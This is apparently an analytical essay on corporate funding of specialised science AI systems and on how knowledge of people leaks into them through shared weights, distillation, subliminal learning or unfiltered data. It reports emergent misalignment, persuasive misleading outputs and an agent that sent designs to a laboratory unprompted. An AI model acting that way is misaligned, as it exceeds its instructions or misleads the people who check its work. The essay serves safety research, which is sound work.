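OpenAI set up OpenAI for Science in autumn 2025 under Kevin Weil, previously its chief product officer, to make its general models more useful to researchers. In April 2026 it divided the group's work among other research teams, and Weil left. In October he launched Warp Sciences, which raised $215 million at a valuation of $865 million to build an automated laboratory for drug chemistry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*.

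Weil found investors, and *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July Wang, another OpenAI researcher, was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug discovery company with no name or product. OpenAI still promotes science. In November it started a blog where researchers can describe how they use its models to analyse data, search the literature and plan experiments, according to OpenAI's *Our new blog for science*. It has given up its separate science group but kept the scientific uses of its assistant. The group wasn't set up to build a restricted system, so no such system lost its funding.

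Microsoft is the best counterexample. It created its AI for Science laboratory in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the laboratory was still producing restricted systems in 2025. MatterGen proposes new crystals with properties the user specifies. Aurora forecasts weather, air pollution and ocean waves. BioEmu generates the range of shapes a protein moves between, a problem Moult described as unsolved. Microsoft trained all three on physical or biological data, not human prose.

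Microsoft pays for its science AI mostly with revenue from office software and cloud computing, which customers can't easily abandon when a better chatbot comes out. It also relied heavily on OpenAI for general models in those years, so it had less reason to move its own scientists into building them. If that reliance helped protect the science work, the protection will weaken as Microsoft develops more frontier models itself.

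The evidence on ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is much thinner. Its researchers built Protenix, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3. 字母榜's *哈萨比斯过河拆桥* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology outlet, names ByteDance alongside DeepMind among companies that are rethinking the role of their science teams, but gives no details of what changed. The commentary presents the end of the AlphaFold team as a new division of labour, with DeepMind working on general AI and Isomorphic turning the biology into products. That is plausible for drugs, but it leaves no obvious place for restricted systems in fields that nobody is trying to commercialise.

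### Why Bell Labs lasted

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, shows that a business can support basic research for much longer. In the half-century after AT&T founded it in 1925, its scientists invented the transistor, developed information theory and created the Unix operating system, and two of them discovered the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Many of these projects had no clear product when they began.

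AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, so no competitor could force it to move physicists to a more urgent project. Its local telephone companies paid it a percentage of their revenue, and it spent part of this on research. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, paid for much of the work on equipment.

Regulation also reduced AT&T's incentive to cut research. Regulators set telephone prices to cover the company's costs plus a reasonable profit, and they generally accepted research as a cost. If AT&T had saved $100 million a year by closing laboratories, regulators could have lowered prices at the next review to pass about that much on to customers, leaving shareholders with little gain. Alphabet, by contrast, can keep whatever it saves on science or spend it on Gemini.

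A legal settlement in 1956 added another kind of protection by confining AT&T largely to regulated communications. AT&T could not move money from physics into a computer business, however promising, so headquarters had fewer winners to pick, in Stein's terms. The settlement let AT&T keep its monopoly but required it to license its existing patents for free. This gave the public a return on research that telephone customers had paid for, which helped AT&T defend its monopoly politically.

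Bell Labs lost this protection when AT&T lost its monopoly. A second antitrust settlement separated AT&T from its local telephone companies in 1984, and long-distance competition grew. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent, whose sales collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000. By 2008 the laboratory's new owner, Alcatel-Lucent, was withdrawing from basic physics. Bell Labs is now part of Nokia and has a much narrower purpose.

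Google's search business once gave DeepMind a weaker version of this shelter. Search was very profitable and faced no serious threat from a rival until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But no regulator reduced what Google could gain by cutting science, and no settlement stopped it from moving researchers to a more profitable product. Once competition arrived, little except its leaders' preferences kept those researchers working on science.

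### Ended, moved or finished?

Meta ended its subsidy although the team had more to do, as its later work on ESM3 shows. Meta kept no comparable group to continue the research. OpenAI moved its spending from a separate science group into general research. Microsoft's subsidy continued at least through 2025.

AlphaFold is a mixed case. DeepMind had met its original goal and still pays for new genomics models, so it has not stopped funding restricted science. But some of the money and many of the people have moved to Gemini. This is a loss for the safety proposal even if Alphabet's total spending on science has grown, because the newer projects tend to replace models restricted by their training with models restricted by how they are used. A budget that counted both as "AI for science" would not show this change.

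Outside investors replaced part of the funding that parent companies withdrew, but mainly for biology research that could lead to new drugs. EvolutionaryScale and Warp Sciences, like Isomorphic, could point to drug companies as future customers. A team without such customers might have to rely on a government or a charity after losing its parent's support.

A project's form also affects how much of it survives a change in the parent company's priorities. AlphaFold had a narrow goal, needed a patient parent only for the few years one small team took to reach it, and left behind a published design that others could copy. A general science system of the kind Hubinger proposed would need far more money over a longer period, and a half-finished one would be worth much less than half the cost of the whole. Its developer would have to resist winner-picking through several generations of rival assistants.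 Publishing the weights could protect the system against a change of priorities, as it did for AlphaFold's users, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to give everyone a system that powerful.

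## Do general models make restricted science systems unnecessary?

General models have largely made restricted science systems unnecessary in mathematics. Scientists still depend on specialised models in genomics, protein structure and weather forecasting, though general agents have begun to call some of these as tools.

A developer can lose its reason to fund a science system even when the system works well. Suppose the system costs 10 a year and would bring in 15 if nothing else could do the job. The developer then improves its assistant, which can now bring in 12 of that 15 at almost no extra cost. The science system now adds only 3, so the developer loses 7 a year by keeping it, even though it is still better at science than the assistant.

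### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. One of them, AlphaProof, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step and rejects wrong proofs without human help. But people had written far too few Lean proofs to train a strong system.

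Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how the team got round this. It fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A second network, the solver, tried to prove or disprove each statement. The solver combined a pre-trained language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the solver trained on it and could then attempt harder problems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) adds that on the hardest problems AlphaProof also generated millions of variants and learned from those.

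In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model instead suggests extra points or lines for the diagram, and a symbolic engine works out what follows by applying fixed rules of deduction. One problem at the 2024 contest was to prove that two angles add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point that formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle, which gave the engine the similar triangles it needed. It took 19 seconds once the problem was in a form the system could use. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system solved 84% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 54% for its predecessor.

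Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved, but it failed on both combinatorics problems. However, experts translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

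Both systems already used Gemini in some way. AlphaGeometry 2 used its architecture, but the team trained the language model from scratch on computer-generated geometry, so it is a fairly clear case of restriction by training. AlphaProof is a less clear case. Gemini supplied its practice problems, which were theorems and contain very little information about what people want. But the solver also started from a language model, so how much information about people it contained depends on the text that model was trained on.

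### General models catch up

A year later a general model did better. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and scored 35. It used Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. Gemini read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the four and a half hours allowed. The olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs. According to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), OpenAI also solved five problems, and both companies used general-purpose reasoning models.

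This was not a controlled comparison, because the two years had different problems. The gap between 28 and 35 points is also only one problem. Gemini had help that an ordinary subscriber's assistant lacks, including extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to learn from and some general hints about olympiad problems. But the result mattered commercially in a way that AlphaProof's did not. Few subscribers would probably pay for a program that needs its questions written in Lean, whereas Luong and Lockhart planned to offer a version of the Gemini model to mathematicians and then to subscribers of Google's most expensive consumer plan.

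The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, each announced that their AI systems had earned full marks on the 2026 olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) describes an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who gave the questions to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math. All four scored the full 42 points. Axiom specialises in mathematics and the other three companies sell general models, so olympiad scores no longer distinguish the two kinds of system.

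Formal proof allows a better comparison because Lean checks every proof by the same standard. For a while, developers followed AlphaProof's example and trained models specifically for formal proof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several of these models' results. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, and Aristotle, which includes a fine-tuned proof-search model, reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad.

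By November 2026 a general model could prove theorems without such training. *Eureka* (2026) describes a free public proving service built around DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model with no task-specific preparation. The model writes attempted proofs, and Lean checks them. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a standard set of past Putnam problems, and completed 850 of 866 tasks that involved proving computer programs correct. Part of this success came from restarting from saved work, which raised the share of entries proved across all the benchmarks from 83.4% on the first recorded run to 94.2%. On the 24 olympiad problems, restarts raised the number proved from 5 to 22.

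DeepMind's own work moved in the same direction. Its AlphaProof Nexus, from May 2026, uses AI agents to write Lean proofs for open research problems. The agents solved 9 of the 353 problems they tried, according to Aarhus University, one of whose mathematicians worked on the project. *Eureka* reports that a basic loop, in which a model writes proofs and Lean checks them, solved the same nine problems as the full agent but cost more on the hardest ones. Aarhus University notes that the strongest systems for mathematics, formal or informal, are now typically built on general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

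General models have also contributed to research without Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aletheia, an agent that runs on Gemini Deep Think, solved the main case of a problem that Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. The problem was one of four Erdős problems that DeepMind reported solving autonomously in December 2025. In August 2026 two mathematicians proved Crouzeix's conjecture, which concerns how large a function of a matrix can become. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and finding a promising lead, and worked out the final proof themselves. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, alongside Lean proofs that an OpenAI model produced.

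Some AI systems for mathematics are still specialised. Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence built TongGeometry, which solves and invents olympiad geometry problems. Three of its problems have appeared in real competitions. Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) reports its developers' claim that it beat its American competitors in less than half the time and on simpler hardware. A narrow system can therefore still be cheaper to run, but geometry is a small part of mathematics, and few companies would fund a laboratory to save money on it.

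### Does it matter who checks the proof?

The change from AlphaProof to Gemini also meant that human markers, rather than Lean, checked the proofs. The markers found most of Gemini's proofs easy to follow. On Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits, this is a step backwards, because a model that can predict what convinces mathematicians could write an attractive proof with a hidden gap. The olympiad's coordinators confirmed that Gemini's answers were complete and correct, so that did not happen here.

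AlphaProof Nexus and *Eureka* restore the mechanical check while keeping the general model, which weakens the case for restriction by training in mathematics. A smaller risk remains, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. A person still has to check that the statement is the one they cared about.

### Fields that depend on measurements

Mathematics suits general models unusually well because books and papers contain most of what a mathematician needs, and a computer can easily check an answer. Biology has neither advantage. For example, nobody has measured what most single-letter changes to DNA do inside a heart cell, so a model can't look up their effects in the literature.

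AlphaGenome 2 is a specialised model that fills the gap. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) describes a network that takes in a million letters of human or mouse DNA and a "condition", which may be a tissue, a cell type or a cell state, and predicts what a laboratory would measure in that condition. The team first trained eight versions from different random starting points, then distilled them into one network by training it to reproduce their average predictions on randomly mutated DNA. Finally, they trained the system on data from individual human cells, drawn from a collection of 107 million cell profiles. Biological measurements were used throughout training, so the network is restricted by its training much as AlphaFold is.

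In the most informative test, the model had to find DNA variants that cause a particular type of cell to use a gene more or less. The researchers compared models at the point where 90% of each model's picks were correct. At that threshold, AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many of the true variants as before. It outperformed a fine-tuned version of the first AlphaGenome and specialised models trained on the same datasets used in the test.

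The broader model performed better in genomics too, but its breadth came from covering more cell types rather than from training on human text. This is mildly encouraging for Hubinger's STEM AI, which needs that kind of breadth. But predicting how DNA behaves is still a much narrower task than reasoning about science in general.

DeepMind takes different approaches to its specialised models. The day before it announced AlphaGenome 2, it released Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to Dotson, DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship general model, with helping robots learn new skills faster. A robot that works beside people and takes instructions from them has more obvious uses for a general model than a genome predictor does.

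AlphaFold estimates how reliable its protein structure predictions are, which gives it an advantage over general models apart from accuracy. Pushmeet Kohli told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that biologists would have been reluctant to use AlphaFold without these estimates. Even if it were right 99% of the time, someone unlucky could spend a year or two pursuing a false structure and then warn everyone else against using it. Kohli said that language models at the time lacked such calibrated estimates of their own reliability. Later models may be better at this, so a developer shouldn't count on the advantage lasting.

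Weather forecasting is even further from ordinary language. DeepMind's WeatherNext models learn from decades of global temperature, wind, pressure and humidity records, and predict how the atmosphere will change from its current state. One of them, GenCast, covers the Earth's surface with a grid of about a million points and tracks 84 values at each, or roughly 87 million numbers at any moment. In tests that DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2024, GenCast beat the main physics-based ensemble forecast from Europe's weather centre on 97% of 1,320 measures. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, which shows how uncertain the weather is.

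None of these comparisons includes a general assistant. AlphaGenome 2 was compared with other DNA models and GenCast with a simulation of the atmosphere, so the results don't measure how far behind Gemini would be, as the olympiad once did. The behaviour of general agents is better evidence. When given such a problem, they often use a specialised model or its results.

### An agent with specialised tools

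Google's AI co-scientist, released in 2025, is an early example of using a general model to organise scientific work. As Kohli explained to Sequoia Capital, one copy of Gemini proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, and others rank and edit them. The first answer may be little better than plain Gemini's, but the results improve over days of computing. Kohli suspected that Gemini was better at recognising a good idea than at producing one. The critic is a language model, whereas AlphaEvolve uses scoring code, so an untested hypothesis can rank highly because it sounds plausible.

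Google has since turned this approach into a family of products. At its 2026 developer conference, it announced Gemini for Science, a collection of experimental tools for generating hypotheses, running computational studies and working with the literature, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグルのAIが研究のボトルネックを解消、計算・仮説・文献を支援する「Gemini for Science」* (2026). It has also added scientific "skills" to its Antigravity platform. *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents skills for searching chemical compounds and proposing new ones. *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) describes combining Gemini's chemical reasoning with established software for mass spectrometry, which identifies a molecule from the masses of its fragments.

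The search for antimicrobial peptides shows how the parts fit together. IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026) describes the division of labour:

1. A researcher sets the biological goal, such as a peptide that kills a certain kind of bacterium, and decides on the strategy.
2. The agent searches several databases. One is UniProt, a public catalogue that includes millions of proteins whose function nobody knows.
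3. ProtNLM, a specialised Google model, predicts what an unknown protein does from its sequence of amino acids.
4. The agent fetches predicted structures from the AlphaFold database and highlights the important regions in a 3D viewer. The researcher can mark other regions and ask about them.
5. The agent brings together the structural analysis and the relevant literature, and the researcher chooses which candidates to pursue.
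6. A laboratory tests the choice. One new peptide, which the software predicted would act against a bacterium that infects the airways, had reached this stage by October 2026.

The first five steps used to take days of work across separate databases and now fit into one session.

The agent, unlike AlphaFold, has models of people, and it controls much of what the researcher sees. Suppose the search finds 200 candidates and the specialised tools score all of them accurately. If the agent presents five with a persuasive summary, the selection may mislead even if every number shown is right. Restricting the tools doesn't prevent this. It would help more to have ordinary code rank all 200 by a fixed rule and show the researcher the full list. Testing the chosen peptide on bacteria in the laboratory is also a good safeguard, because the summary can't affect the result, but the test doesn't reveal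 what the agent left out.

People without much scientific training can also run such agents. In *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026), an investment research firm describes spending three months designing proteins with an internal Anthropic model. In one overnight run, the model started more than 300 sub-agents on more than 300 graphics chips to design and score proteins, then, without further instructions, sent the results to a laboratory. A user who can't judge the science has to rely on the agent's account of it, so tools whose outputs only an expert can interpret protect that user less.

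### Replaced, or kept as instruments?

On the pessimistic reading, mathematics came first only because its answers are easiest to check, and other sciences will follow. Specialised models will look like a temporary substitute used until general ones were good enough. DeepMind's transfer of AlphaFold researchers to Gemini would then be an early sign of what will happen to other specialist teams. Even if a general model can't predict the weather from text, it may be able to write and train a forecasting model whenever a customer needs one. In that case, specialised models will still exist, but there may no longer be a permanent team to build them.

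On the other reading, specialised models are instruments, like telescopes, and become more useful as their users become more capable. An agent that can plan a hundred experiments has more use for AlphaGenome 2 than a biologist who has time for three. Suppose a genome model costs 10 a year and earns 2 from direct sales, but laboratories will pay 11 more for an agent that includes it. Dropping the model would save 10 and lose 13 in revenue. The model would therefore pass the incremental cost test from the economics of cross-subsidy, and the developer would keep it without subsidising it from the assistant's revenue.

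That calculation depends on the developer having something its rivals lack. If an open model is almost as good, the agent can call that one for free, and the 11 shrinks towards zero. Protein structure prediction may already be near this point, since OpenFold3 and Boltz-2 are open. The peptide search relied on AlphaFold's stored predictions, which remain useful even if Google spends little on the next version. Google has more to protect in genomics. It offers AlphaGenome 2 freely for non-commercial research but limits commercial use to a preview, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026). This leaves room to charge drug companies later.

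The evidence so far suggests that general models make restricted systems unnecessary in fields that rely mostly on reasoning, but not in fields that rely on measurements. A genome or weather model can remain useful as a tool because it does one thing that a general agent does badly. This pattern is awkward for the safety proposal because Hubinger's STEM AI would have to choose problems, form hypotheses and plan work across many sciences, and companies now give those jobs to Gemini.

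## Does sharing weights or training data bring knowledge of people into a science system?

A science system that uses an assistant's weights starts with everything the assistant has learned about people, and developers have no reliable way to remove that knowledge. Training the system on some of the same text as the assistant also brings in at least some of that knowledge. A network that starts from random weights and learns only from physical data avoids both problems.

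### Using the assistant itself

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, a general assistant model, so only the tasks it is given restrict it. A developer could go further by training the assistant to refuse questions about people or by screening its answers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that such measures limit what a model outputs but leave the underlying ability intact.

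Another option is unlearning, or training a finished model to lose a particular ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a leading method, circuit breaking, as a way to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity when an unwanted topic comes up. In ordinary tests, it worked about as well as never teaching the model the topic. But it soon failed under further training on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with biology.

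Roland and colleagues tried a different unlearning method on four technical subjects. Further training on about half a million tokens (short pieces of text) from a removed subject restored most of what the model had lost. A company that constantly customises its models would therefore struggle to keep any subject unlearned, and knowledge of people is much broader than knowledge of hazardous biology.

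### Fine-tuning an assistant on science

A company could fine-tune its assistant on proteins and equations until it discussed nothing else, and the result might look like a restricted science system while still containing the assistant's knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. The abilities seem to be gone, but a little more training on a relevant task revives them.

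Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

In a second version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect did not appear. The code was the same in both versions, so the different result must have come from what the request implied about the intentions of the code's author. A network without models of people could not have responded to those implied intentions.

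*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment but affects some questions much more than others. The model's internal activity before the fine-tuning helped to predict which ones, so what a model learned earlier still shapes how it responds to narrow training.

Accurate data about proteins isn't evidence that its authors had bad intentions, so it is much less likely than flawed code to make a model hostile. But the experiment shows that narrow training data doesn't produce a narrow system. A fine-tuned assistant can be an excellent scientific tool, but however much science its developer adds, only how people use it is restricted.

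### Distilling from an assistant

In distillation, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher", so a science system can learn from an assistant without containing any of the assistant's weights. What it learns about people depends mainly on what those outputs contain. If the assistant writes a million explanations of chemistry, the science system learns how people explain things and what they find convincing, much as it would from textbooks. The developer could try to prevent this by training the science system only on outputs that are numbers, formulas or code.

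In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that even this may not be enough. They showed that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal.
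2. The teacher continued sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's standard opening instructions. The share reached 97.9% when the opening instructions called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing.

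Scientific data can carry preferences too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports similar effects when the teacher's outputs were symbols for chemical elements, solutions to maths problems or Python code. The student often acquired a preference close to the teacher's, but not the same one. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. A developer who tested the student only for the teacher's known preference could easily miss the others it had acquired.

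But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned their students with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they tested the student without the standard opening instructions it had seen in training. In the wolf experiment, removing those instructions reduced the share from 50.4% to 12.9%.

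In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights, so it isn't just a by-product of LoRA. A developer still can't easily predict when it will occur.

These experiments transferred preferences, and a preference for wolves is very different from a model of what people think. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference. It reports that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Cancelling the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. For four animals, adding the shift directly did not change the model's stated preferences,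 and students didn't learn to prefer those animals from numbers either.

On this account, the student already has the concept of a wolf, and the numbers only make it more prominent. A network trained only on protein structures has no such concept to strengthen. Subliminal learning is therefore a serious concern when the student is a language model, which could pick up an assistant's unwanted aims from data that looks purely scientific. Subliminal learning is much weaker evidence that a protein model could learn about people from numbers.

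A distilled model can even lack knowledge that its teacher had. O'Brien and colleagues cite a small study by Lee and colleagues, who distilled models on filtered data and found that the student models durably lacked the unwanted ability. Those students had at most 500 million weights, and the researchers tried to restore the ability with only 500 steps of fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer fine-tuning.

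### Starting from the same initial weights

Before training, engineers set a network's weights to random numbers. These contain no knowledge of people, so a science system could start from the same weights as an assistant without gaining any such knowledge. The shared start matters if one network later learns from the other.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this case. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in a simple form. Suppose that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δθ. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then shift by about J Δθ. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small step towards matching those outputs, its weights change in proportion to:

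JᵀJ Δθ

Here Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives |J Δθ|², which can't be negative because it is a square. The student's first step therefore moves it towards the teacher overall, or at worst not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

For example, imagine a network with two weights and a visible output equal to their sum. The second weight also controls a hidden ability. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 3 and its second by 1, so the output rises by 4. The student is trained only to match that output, which raises both of its weights equally and happens to move its hidden ability in the same direction as the teacher's.

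The theorem doesn't guarantee this for every ability. If the teacher's second weight had fallen by 1, the output would have risen by 2. The student would still have raised both weights, which would have moved the hidden ability the wrong way. The theorem also doesn't cover the thousands of steps in real training.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They trained a teacher model to read handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three more with no assigned meaning. The student model started from the same random weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise, and copied only the three meaningless outputs. Across 100 runs, it still learned to read digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed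 the part of each training step that happened to improve digit reading, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student copied the three outputs as well as before.

This result matters more for science systems than the animal experiments do, because the student gained an ability instead of a preference. But the network was tiny, and its meaningless outputs were unusually good at passing on the ability. Zhang and Chen also tried more ordinary outputs. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and the student copied only the teacher's answers about handwritten digits. A small, simple network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, and networks designed for images picked up almost none. A protein model that copied only a teacher's predicted shapes would probably pick up little of the teacher's other abilities.

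Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that it does, because networks with different starting weights connect a preference to different patterns in the numbers. Blank and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from differences in how models represent concepts. Tang and colleagues tested the question more directly with many versions of Pythia, a family of small open language models. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students had learned from a teacher without the preference.

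| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, though it is much stronger with one. The preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, in 14% of runs.

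Different starting weights give less protection when the student copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of its finished text. Companies often distil models this way because it conveys more information. Using this method, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In one such pair, the effect almost disappeared when they excluded animal names from the probabilities. This channel isn't available in a science system that outputs coordinates or energies, because those outputs contain no words.

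They also found that a student has to learn a good deal before it can pick up preferences. Teachers late in their training passed almost no preferences to students that had completed only 2,000 of 143,000 steps. A network with no language training should pick up even less, though they didn't test one.

Generating new random starting weights takes almost no compute, so a developer has no good reason to reuse the assistant's. It should check that the two sets are different. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, so they had to train new models.

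None of this helps if "initial weights" means the weights of a partly trained assistant. Training on general text gives a model internal models of people before it is trained as a chatbot, and a science system built on that model is a fine-tuned language model like any other.

### Sharing only filtered data

A developer could instead train a new language model on the assistant's data after removing unwanted text. The best-known test of this approach is the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues that the Singapore Consensus cites. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program searched each document for terms connected with hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a gentler version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put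 the harmless ones back.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. The effect of filtering also lasted much longer than the effect of unlearning. The filtered models were still resistant to relearning the missing knowledge when researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

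Filtering may have a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of about 7,000, measured in computing. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while large ones also learn specialised facts that the remaining text doesn't contain.

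That explanation suggests that knowledge of people would be hard to filter out. A model doesn't learn virology from text about physics, but people wrote that text for other people, so a larger model might learn more about people from whatever text remains after filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. In this respect, models of humans are more like the general tendencies.

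Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the safety proposal by removing text about AI. Their program flagged about 9% of the training data, including science fiction about evil machines, and they trained a model on the rest. The model then chose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of imaginary situations, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its own values. On questions based on articles, it chose the unsafe action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on all the data. On questions based on textbooks, the figures were 22% and 40%.

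Adding text reduced unsafe choices even more than removing text did. When the researchers kept all the original data and added stories in which AI systems behaved well, unsafe choices on the article questions fell to 9%. This suggests that a developer who only wants good behaviour may do better by teaching a model about good conduct than by withholding text from it. But Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits concerns a system's ability to mislead its auditors, which a well-behaved model could still have.

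The evidence on models of people is therefore indirect. These experiments removed text about biology, medicine or AI, and Tice and colleagues measured which actions their model chose, not how well it could predict a person. A similar experiment with text about people would be affordable. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $96,000 at Google Cloud's price of $4.79 an hour.

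The hardest part would be deciding what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it removes are hazardous. For every 100 hazardous documents, it would therefore remove 98 and also discard about 125 harmless ones. That loss is tolerable for a rare topic, but a filter for traces of human thought that made errors on this scale might leave hardly any text.

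Text about people that a filter misses also matters. If a filter let through one token in a thousand from a set of 550 billion, 550 million tokens about people would remain. Shilov and colleagues trained a much smaller model without biology, and it needed only about 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model.

If a developer used an assistant to choose which scientific texts a new model learned from, the choices might also pass on some of the assistant's tendencies. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that scores existing data by how well it agrees with a model that has a particular preference, then keeps the best matches. A second model trained on the selection can acquire the preference, although the first model wrote none of the text. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that this works even between different families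 of models. Choosing the texts by simple published rules would be safer.

A model trained on filtered data can still learn from what its users show it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the biology that had been removed from the training data, and the models used them to answer questions. A science system trained without text about people could likewise learn about them from its operators' messages or from a psychology paper it found through a search. To keep the restriction, the developer would also have to control what the system reads after training.

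### Confining knowledge to removable parts

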